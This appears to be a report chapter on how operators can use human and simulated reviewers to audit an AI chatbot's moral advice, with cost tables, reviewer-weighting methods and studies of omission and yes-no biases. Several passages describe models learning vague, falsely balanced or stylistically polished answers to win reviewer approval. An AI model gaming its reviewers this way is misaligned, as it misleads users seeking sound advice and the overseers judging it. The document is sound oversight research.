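Reviewers on fixed pay have no financial incentive to invent objections, but also none to look carefully. The operator can partly make up for the missing incentive to be careful by having reviewers list the claims they checked. Fixed pay doesn't deter campaigners, because they aren't objecting for the money.

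### Planting defects and sound answers

The operator can test reviewers directly by mixing in answers he has already checked. Suppose he gives Ruth and George 20 answers with a known defect and 20 without one.

| Reviewer | Defective answers caught | Sound answers objected to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 60 points |
| George | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 points |

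George catches more defects, but only because he objects to nearly everything. If the operator paid reviewers for each planted defect they caught, George would earn more than Ruth. Paying by the difference favours Ruth and makes inventing objections pointless, as long as reviewers can't recognise the planted answers.

Half of the planted answers should favour a move and half should favour staying. If Ruth catches nine of the ten defects in answers that favour a move but only five of the ten in answers that favour staying, the operator knows how one-sided her reviews are. He can also send the original care-home answer and the corrected one to different reviewers who hold the same view. If they reject both versions equally often, they are objecting to the conclusion rather than the defect.

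Planted answers take up reviewing time, and 20 of them give only a rough estimate. Ruth's true rate of catching defects could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. The operator can also plant only the kinds of defects he already knows about, so a reviewer who is good at noticing unfamiliar ones may get no credit. People from both camps should check an answer before he counts it as sound. Otherwise he might penalise the one reviewer who finds a defect he missed.

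### What happened when Twitter rewarded agreement

An operator can also give more weight to reviewers with good records. Without planted answers, the operator has to decide what a good record is, and the easiest measure is how often a reviewer agrees with the final result. Twitter adopted a version of this for Community Notes in September 2022. Volunteers gained points when their ratings matched a note's final status and lost points when they didn't. New volunteers needed a minimum score before they could write notes.

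Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this rule pushed people with minority views to conform. They estimated each rater's position on the viewpoint scale that bridging uses, before and after October 1, 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the minority side also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, a drop of 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

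These changes fit the argument but don't prove it. Twitter also made notes visible to all American users that October, relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and got a new owner. The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could even be good news, if people had started judging notes more on quality. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of controversial and other notes doesn't identify the cause.

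They also describe how conformity would distort the results. In their model, a rater reports

*ρ* × her own opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × the result she expects,

where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. Suppose Ruth would honestly give the care-home answer 0.2 out of 1, but expects it to end up with 0.8. If *ρ* is 0.5, she reports 0.5, and the operator sees a lukewarm reviewer instead of an opponent. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that *ρ* falls as an item becomes more controversial, so the operator would lose the most information on the questions that divide people most. They prove that under their model the minority looks smaller than it is.

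### Two ways to weight reviewers

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how consistent they are. First they fit the usual bridging equation, which predicts each rating from the rater's leniency, the note's score and how well their viewpoints match. They then measure how far each rater's actual ratings were from the predictions, and fit the equation again with each rater weighted by

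1 / (average squared error).

Someone who always disagrees with the majority can have a high weight, because the equation learns to predict her disagreement. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the new method's average error in predicting the following week's ratings was 5.7% lower than the standard equation's, and its median error was 28% lower. But predicting ratings more accurately doesn't necessarily mean finding good notes, and the researchers say that whether their rule would change how people behave is a separate question.

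Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, instead estimate how strongly each rater responds to quality. They multiply the note's score in the bridging equation by a number for each rater, which is 1 by default. To set a rater's number, they remove the effects of leniency and viewpoint from her ratings, then check whether what remains rises and falls with the notes' estimated quality. If it does, her number is high and her ratings count for more; otherwise her number moves towards 0.

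The researchers tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. They randomly split each rater's history in half and compared the estimates from the two halves. For people with over 500 ratings, the estimates were similar (a correlation of 0.89), so the measure seems to capture a stable trait, but the correlation for all raters was only 0.41. The new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard one. However, the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each method's early scores with its own later ones, so a method that quickly reached the wrong score would also do well.

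They therefore also simulated ratings for notes whose true quality they had set. When half the raters ignored quality, the error in the notes' scores fell from 0.324 to 0.204.

The method was less effective against organised attacks. Goyal and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 80 raters who all gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The squared change in the attacked notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller than under the standard method, so most of the damage remained. The attackers already had established records, and the researchers warn that someone could build a good reputation to misuse it later.

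### Predictable dissent and informative dissent

Goyal and colleagues considered weighting raters by consistency but rejected it because, they argue, it rewards people for being predictable, including partisans who always back their own side and raters who give everything the same rating. In their data, one version of this weighting gave much more weight to raters with more extreme viewpoints. The criticism applies to Alimohammadi and colleagues' paper, though Goyal and colleagues don't discuss it.

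Suppose Ruth and George each review five answers that favour a move. Four contain a false claim about dementia, and the operator has corrected the fifth.

| | George | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Rejects all five | Rejects the four false ones, approves the corrected one |
| Predicted chance of approval for each answer | 5% | 20% |
| Average squared error | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Weight | 400 | 6.25 |

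George's verdicts count 64 times as much as Ruth's, even though he doesn't distinguish the sound answer from the defective ones. Most of Ruth's error comes from the one answer she approved, and that verdict is the most useful of the ten. If many other reviewers also approved the corrected answer, the equation would give it a higher score and her approval would add less to her error, but George's verdicts would still count for more than hers.

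Dissent can be predictable without being informative. Alimohammadi and colleagues are right that an operator shouldn't penalise Ruth for usually being in the minority. But he can learn about defects from her dissent only if it would change when he corrected the answer.

Goyal and colleagues' method handles George better, because his ratings don't rise and fall with quality. But the method estimates quality from the ratings themselves. If most reviewers on both sides believe the false claim about dementia, the defective answers will get high scores, and Ruth's correct rejections may make her look insensitive to quality. The researchers reply that an expert who notices what others miss will gain influence once later ratings prove her right. This may happen with a public news story, as more facts come out, but it is less likely with private advice to one family, unless the operator tells reviewers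 what the specialist found.

An operator could use either method for large numbers of ratings, but should check the weights against answers with planted defects. If George's weight is 64 times Ruth's and he rejects sound and defective answers equally often, the weights are wrong.

### What a model learns from the verdicts

A model trained on reviewers' verdicts can go wrong even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose the chatbot drafts four replies to the son:

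- **Clear:** have someone assess whether she can decide, and respect her refusal if she can.
- **Vague:** this is a very personal decision with many considerations on both sides, so talk it over as a family.
- **One-sided:** move her, because her safety matters more than her wishes.
- **Harsh:** stop visiting, so that she finds out what living alone is like.

Half of the reviewers let safety outweigh a refusal (view A), and half don't (view B). The last three columns show scores that a developer might use as the reward.

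| Draft | Approval in A | Approval in B | Approval in the worst-off group | Chance that two reviewers disagree | Share who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 90% | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| Vague | 80% | 80% | **80%** | 32% | 20% |
| One-sided | 100% | 0% | 0% | **50%** | 50% |
| Harsh | 10% | 10% | 10% | 18% | **90%** |

A chatbot that needs its opponents' approval learns to be vague. A developer worried about bland answers might reward disagreement instead, but this favours the one-sided draft, which splits reviewers evenly. A developer worried about flattery might reward answers that people reject, which favours the harsh draft. None of these three scores favours the clear draft, because none measures whether the advice is sound or useful.

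The vague draft has no false premise for reviewers to report, so checking for defects won't remove it. The operator has to ask reviewers separately whether the reply would help the son decide. The operator could also change the facts in the son's message and see whether the reply changes. If the reply is the same for a mother with advanced dementia as for a mother with none, it isn't answering the son's question.

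A model can also learn false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. The chatbot might write that some people think early dementia takes away a person's ability to decide, while others disagree. Reviewers on both sides might like the even-handed tone, but medical guidance settles the point, so the answer would leave the son less informed. The chatbot could fairly say that people disagree about whether safety should outweigh a refusal from someone who is able to decide.

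### In defence of neutral answers

Neutral answers can still be good ones. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two answers from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of political slant, both on whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or possible deterrence. A Google model prompted to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and correctly said that the states remain divided. The neutral answer left out less and was just as accurate about the state of opinion.

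People in the study rated neutral answers higher in quality, trusted them more, and said they would be more likely to use the models that gave them. Neutrality also seems appropriate when people agree on the facts but disagree about values. One company's chatbot may answer the same moral question for millions of people, and a user who gets both sides can still reach her own conclusion.

But the study measured people's impressions, and Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral without being correct. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", and that some facts and principles may matter more than avoiding the appearance of slant. A neutral answer may also favour the status quo. If the son reads balanced arguments and does nothing, his mother stays at home, as one side wanted.

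The evidence that training for approval makes models evasive is still indirect. Westwood and his co-authors changed the prompt rather than the training, and the more ambivalent answers they got were not necessarily evasive. The complaints about AI-written Community Notes suggest that AI systems can make their writing less objectionable to both sides without making it more accurate. A developer who rewards approval from both sides should test for evasiveness by including questions with a clear factual answer and giving no credit for replies that treat the facts as a matter of opinion.

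## What a mixed panel catches and what it costs

An operator pays for reviewers to read the answers and for someone to check their objections. The experiments with arguments, headlines and tweets don't show how many defects a mixed panel would find in AI moral answers, so the following figures are hypothetical. They show where the costs come from and which costs would change an operator's choice.

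### Five ways to review 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers that favour moving a reluctant parent, and 100 of them have a defect. Reviewers who hold view A, that a parent's safety can outweigh her refusal, agree with the answers. They catch 30% of the defects and wrongly object to 10% of the sound answers. Reviewers who hold view B, that her refusal should settle the matter, catch 60% of the defects and wrongly object to 30% of the sound answers. Four in five available reviewers hold view A.

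A randomly chosen reviewer catches a defect with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she finds about 36 of the 100. She objects to a sound answer with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, which produces 126 false alarms from 900 sound answers.

When two people review an answer, a defect escapes only if both miss it. Tom, who holds view A, misses a defect with probability 0.7, and Ruth, who holds view B, does so with probability 0.4. The probability that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so together they catch 72 of 100 defects. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent, meaning that Ruth is equally likely to miss a defect whether or not Tom does.

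| Design | Chance of catching a defect | Defects caught | Chance of flagging a sound answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random reviewer | 0.36 | 36 | 0.14 | 126 |
| One opponent | 0.60 | 60 | 0.30 | 270 |
| Two random reviewers | 1 − 0.64² = 0.59 | 59 | 1 − 0.86² = 0.26 | 234 |
| One from each side, either can object | 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 | 72 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 | 333 |
| One from each side, both must object | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 18 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 27 |

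Suppose each review costs $4 (20 minutes at $12 an hour) and checking a flagged answer costs $10. With one opponent, the 1,000 reviews cost $4,000 and the 330 checks cost $3,300. The total is $7,300, or about $122 for each of the 60 defects.

| Design | Total cost | Cost per defect caught |
|---|---|---|
| One random reviewer | $5,620 | $156 |
| One opponent | $7,300 | $122 |
| Two random reviewers | $10,934 | $185 |
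| One from each side, either can object | $12,050 | $167 |
| One from each side, both must object | $8,450 | $469 |

Using one opponent costs the least per defect found, but still misses 40 defects. If Tom is added, he finds 12 of those for another $4,750, or about $396 each. That may be worth it if a defect could lead a family to override the wishes of someone who is able to decide, but not if the defect is a minor omission.

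Requiring both reviewers to object catches fewer defects than Tom would alone, because it discards his correct objections when Ruth doesn't share them. But it saves checking time, since 40% of its flags are correct, compared with 18% of the flags from one opponent.

In the model, two opponents would catch 84 defects with 459 false alarms, at about $160 per defect, which beats one reviewer from each side on both measures. With a mixed pair, though, the operator doesn't need to know which way an answer leans, because one of the two will oppose it. A mixed pair may also be better if people who share a view tend to miss the same things. A second opponent adds less than Tom does if she catches fewer than 30% of the defects the first one missed.

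### What would change the ranking

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a flag costs more than $44 | One random reviewer is cheaper per defect than one opponent |
| Checking a flag costs more than $167 | Requiring both to object is the cheapest of the five designs |
| Recruiting an opponent adds more than about $2 to each review | One random reviewer is cheaper than one opponent |
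| Opponents catch fewer than 41% of defects | One random reviewer is cheaper than one opponent |

The cost of checking each objection matters because opposed reviewers raise many false alarms. Looking up whether early dementia removes a person's ability to decide might take a few minutes. Deciding whether an answer should have mentioned a daily carer could take two adjudicators and a specialist, which would cost far more than $10.

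The most doubtful assumption is probably that opponents catch twice as many defects as supporters. In Martel and colleagues' survey about headlines, opposition raised the odds of flagging a headline by only about a quarter, whether it was true or false. If the same were true here, an opponent would catch 35 defects and raise 110 false alarms, at $156 per defect compared with $169 for a random reviewer. A mixed pair would catch 54 defects and two random reviewers would catch 52, so the benefit of mixing would almost disappear. The effect may be different for moral advice, so the operator should measure how much more opponents catch before paying for a mixed panel.

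When defects are rarer, every design costs more per defect caught, but the cheapest design stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers had a defect, one opponent would cost about $1,170 per defect caught and one random reviewer about $1,510.

### Defects that neither side sees

Suppose nobody on either side can see 25 of the 100 defects, perhaps because everyone believes the same false claim. No panel, however large, can then catch more than 75, whereas nine random reviewers would catch 98 if their mistakes were independent. Together, Tom and Ruth catch 66 instead of 72, if each still catches the same number alone.

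The operator can't find the missing defects by comparing the reviewers' reports. He could try the method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population, which is to trap twice and count how many animals turn up both times. Tom finds 30 defects, Ruth finds 60, and 24 appear in both reports. The estimate is 30 × 60 / 24 = 75, which leaves out the 25 defects that neither reviewer could see.

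One possible blind spot is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines 21 samples and finds an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

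Language models can show the same bias more strongly than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, and the models favoured inaction more often. The models also showed this bias on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, but the human participants did not, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. People may therefore share the bias only in some situations. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are no longer current.

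The researchers also found a strong omission bias in the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training models towards what companies and users considered good behaviour, and that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect them. A mixed panel may still miss these biases, since reviewers who disagree about care homes can all prefer advice to leave things alone.

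Suppose the mother will stay at home unless the son books her a place in a care home, and the chatbot advises him not to book it. In another version, his sister has already booked the place and the mother will move on Monday unless he cancels, and the chatbot advises him not to cancel. The mother's condition and wishes are the same in both versions, but following the advice keeps her at home in the first and moves her to the care home in the second. Ruth would probably approve of the first reply and Tom of the second. Neither reply contains an obvious mistake, so a reviewer would notice the inconsistency only by reading both.

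Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models with pairs like this in *OMIT the Action*. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas, reversing the outcome of doing nothing, and counted how often each model recommended doing nothing in both. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In three model families, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one.

These rates overstate how common the bias is, because the researchers chose dilemmas that divided a panel of five AI personas, each representing a school of moral philosophy. The average rate was about 30% on the chosen dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full set. The eight models in the main test were also mostly small or old. A low rate doesn't guarantee consistency, since Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended acting in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas.

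Lee and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. When a model had to give a tentative answer, argue against it and answer again, the average rate went up. When it had to state a moral principle before answering, the rate went down, although more models then recommended acting in both versions. An operator shouldn't expect to remove the bias by having a model argue against its own answer.

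Someone who thinks causing a harm is worse than allowing it could defend giving different advice in the two versions. An operator can show reviewers both replies and ask whether the difference is justified, but reviewers who share an unexamined preference for inaction may all say yes.

### When "no" means two different things

Human reviewers can also miss a bias they don't share. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A biased model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. If the chatbot says no to the son who asks "Should I move her?" and to another son in the same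 situation who asks "Should I leave her where she is?", two reviewers who each see only one reply can't detect the bias.

A larger experiment shows that this bias has several parts. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, on 20 moral dilemmas with about 1.35 million questions. A model's "no" may reflect a bias toward the word "no", toward that option's position in the question, or toward a negative verdict. Huang varied the wording, order and labels separately to measure each effect on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no effect.

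Every combination had at least one measurable bias. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, reversing the question produced an effect of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "yes" or "no", −0.21 from its position, and almost none from the verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting showed almost no bias on the same test (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A developer who only reversed the question would have missed the largest effect in that model.

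More reasoning reduced some of the biases but did not remove all of them. Letting models state a decision in their own words worked better. They committed to one side in 97.5% of cases, and their decisions closely matched the ratings they gave on numerical scales. This is reassuring about chatbots that reply in full sentences. But Huang never varied the story text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users describe their situation differently.

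*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were also highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". An operator can check for all these effects cheaply by having software send the chatbot reworded versions of each question. Human reviewers then need to read only the pairs where the advice changes.

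### How many reviewers an opinion estimate needs

Two reviewers can find a defect, but they are too few to show how opinion divides in a group. If *n* random members of a group review an answer and the group is evenly split, the estimated share on each side has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). With 12 reviewers and an estimate of 50%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%.

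| Reviewers per group | Margin for one group | Margin for the gap between two groups | Cost per answer for two groups at $4 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±28 points | ±40 points | $96 |
| 48 | ±14 points | ±20 points | $384 |
| 96 | ±10 points | ±14 points | $768 |

The third column matters if the operator wants to say that A and B reviewers disagree. With 12 reviewers in each group, even a gap of 35 points could be due to chance. Reviewing all 1,000 answers with 96 people from each side would cost $768,000, not including the cost of checking objections.

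Research teams usually use fewer reviewers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 people judge which of two actions was preferable in everyday situations. Ten people judged each situation, giving about 23,000 judgments, or roughly 42 per person. When ten judgments split evenly, the margin of error is about ±31 percentage points. At $4 each, 23,000 reviews would cost $92,000, though choosing between two actions takes much less time than completing Ruth's form.

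The operator can save money by estimating opinion across many answers instead of on each one. If a different set of 12 A reviewers judges each of 100 answers, he can use the 1,200 judgments to estimate the group's average approval to within about 3 percentage points. He still won't know which answers divide the group.

### Opponents who get asked too often

Suppose the operator has 100 reviewers, 80 with view A and 20 with view B, and sends each of the 1,000 answers to one person from each side. Each A reviewer reads 12 or 13 answers, and each B reviewer reads 50. At 20 minutes an answer, that takes about four hours for an A reviewer like Tom and nearly 17 for a B reviewer like Ruth. If the operator also wants B reviewers who have dementia in the family, a few people may have to do most of the work.

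Extra paid work may be welcome, but tired reviewers probably miss more. In this case, every answer Ruth reads also tells someone to override a parent's refusal. If she once faced such a move herself, or watched her mother go through one, reading 50 of these answers could be upsetting. The operator can limit how many she gets, let her decline a topic without losing other work, and mix in answers she is likely to accept.

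Relying on a few people also causes delays. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of replying within a day, both members of a pair will do so for 64% of answers. That share falls further if B reviewers have a backlog.

### Keeping a record of people's moral views

Adversarial assignment requires information that many researchers avoid collecting. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares the moral judgments of people and language models, anonymised its annotators, reported their answers only in aggregate and avoided inferring anyone's moral, religious or political characteristics. To pick Ruth to review an answer that favours moving a parent, an operator has to make that inference and attach it to her account.

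If someone stole or misused the file, reviewers could be embarrassed or lose work elsewhere. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. A reviewer who needs the job and has to answer the questionnaire to get it may not be consenting freely.

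The operator can reduce the risk by asking only about the disputed question. He needs to know how much weight Ruth gives a parent's refusal, but not how she votes. He can also delete her answer when the batch is finished, but he has to keep the predicted verdicts for a while if an auditor will check for a friendly panel. An outside body could hold the names separately from the predictions.

Publishing results by viewpoint can also reveal individual reviewers' votes. If a team has only two B reviewers and the report shows that both rejected an answer, their colleagues will know how each of them voted. The operator could combine the results of several answers before publishing them, but readers would then learn less about each answer.

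### Replacing people with simulated reviewers

An operator could avoid most of these drawbacks by simulating the panel, with one language model reviewing each answer from eight worldviews, such as libertarian, collectivist, religious and secularist. But if the model makes the same mistakes in every role, having eight reviews won't help catch them.

AI reviewers often make the same mistakes even when they are different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which 100 people had already judged each item. He estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

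*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of the 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible minority readings.

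Ten human judgments were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people's mistakes overlap too, but much less. Kohli treated the people as interchangeable, so the estimate can't show whether opponents are more independent of each other than allies are. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, Tom and Ruth would catch about 63 defects instead of 72.

Superficial differences between AI reviewers don't seem to help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges trained from the same model with different random starting points. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the same test. Neither comparison used one model in several moral roles, but prompting one model in eight different ways seems unlikely to produce eight independent reviewers.

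Evidence also suggests that models don't play the roles very faithfully. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that longer descriptions made simulated people more alike. In one model, the average distance between internal representations of different people fell by nearly 60% as the researchers added details beyond age and gender. Groups that disagreed strongly in real data, including on moral dilemmas, often gave similar answers when simulated.

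In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) replaced the entire demographic identity in the prompt, and the model's predicted survey answers moved by less than 2% of its prediction error. The main test used Mistral-7B, a small older model. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) also found that telling models a person's age, gender or student status made little difference to the models' moral judgments. Earlier work cited by Robbani found that politics and personality had the strongest effects on simulated moral positions, so an operator should probably describe the disputed view directly.

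*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) reports that simulated groups differed less from one another than real groups do, but that answers within each group varied more. The researchers found no sign that models simulated rare groups, such as Republican atheists, worse than others after allowing for the small number of real people in those groups.

Individual dissenters are harder to simulate. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses examples of a person's past judgments to predict new ones. When the person disagreed with the consensus, it predicted their exact answer about 36% of the time, while predicting the consensus answer would always be wrong in these cases. But the predictions were less accurate for people who disagreed with others more often, and those are the reviewers an operator most wants to replace with a simulation.

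The operator might not notice the problem when he tests the simulation. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses simulated annotators, split into a larger and a smaller group, to examine a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely did, even when it made fewer random errors than the annotators, because it disagreed with most of them. To test a simulated Ruth, the operator has to compare it with people like Ruth rather than with the whole pool.

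Academic peer review offers a closer comparison, because reviewers write down what they think is wrong. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 75,800 reviews for a machine-learning conference. A detector had classified about 21% of them as AI-generated. Reviews of different papers were slightly more alike if they were classified as AI-generated, with an average similarity of 0.486 against 0.467 for the rest.

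The gap was larger when the researchers generated new AI reviews for 60 papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. A shared writing style could explain some of this, but the difference grew when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions. AI reviewers also reused general questions that could apply to almost any paper. In a moral review, the equivalent might be a comment that the answer should "consider other perspectives", which wouldn't help anyone find the false claim about dementia.

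AI reviewers can still find mistakes. Baumann and colleagues describe a survey at another conference in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and contain technical errors of their own. AI systems are therefore more promising as an extra check for defects than as a substitute for people who disagree. AI reviewers also gave papers higher scores, by 0.45 points on average, after the researchers had a model rewrite them without changing the science. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to improve its style instead of its advice.

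Simulations could also help decide which answers people should read. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used six models to simulate answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries, and tested whether disagreement among the models revealed unreliable estimates. Disagreement was a better sign of unreliability for estimates of the difference between two groups than for estimates about one group (scores of 0.87 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing). A mistake that all the models share can cancel out when it affects both groups equally. So a simulation may be better at predicting whether B reviewers will object more than A reviewers than at predicting how many will object.

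Zerhoudi also simulated sending the most disputed 20% of comparisons to people. Suppose the operator sends the 200 most disputed of his 1,000 answers to mixed pairs, and those 200 contain 40 of the 100 defects. The pairs catch about 29 of the 40 at $86 per defect caught, roughly half the price per defect of reviewing everything, but no person reads the other 60 defective answers. If all the models judge answers as if early dementia takes away a person's ability to decide, the care-home answer is likely to be among those 60, because the models will tend to agree about it.
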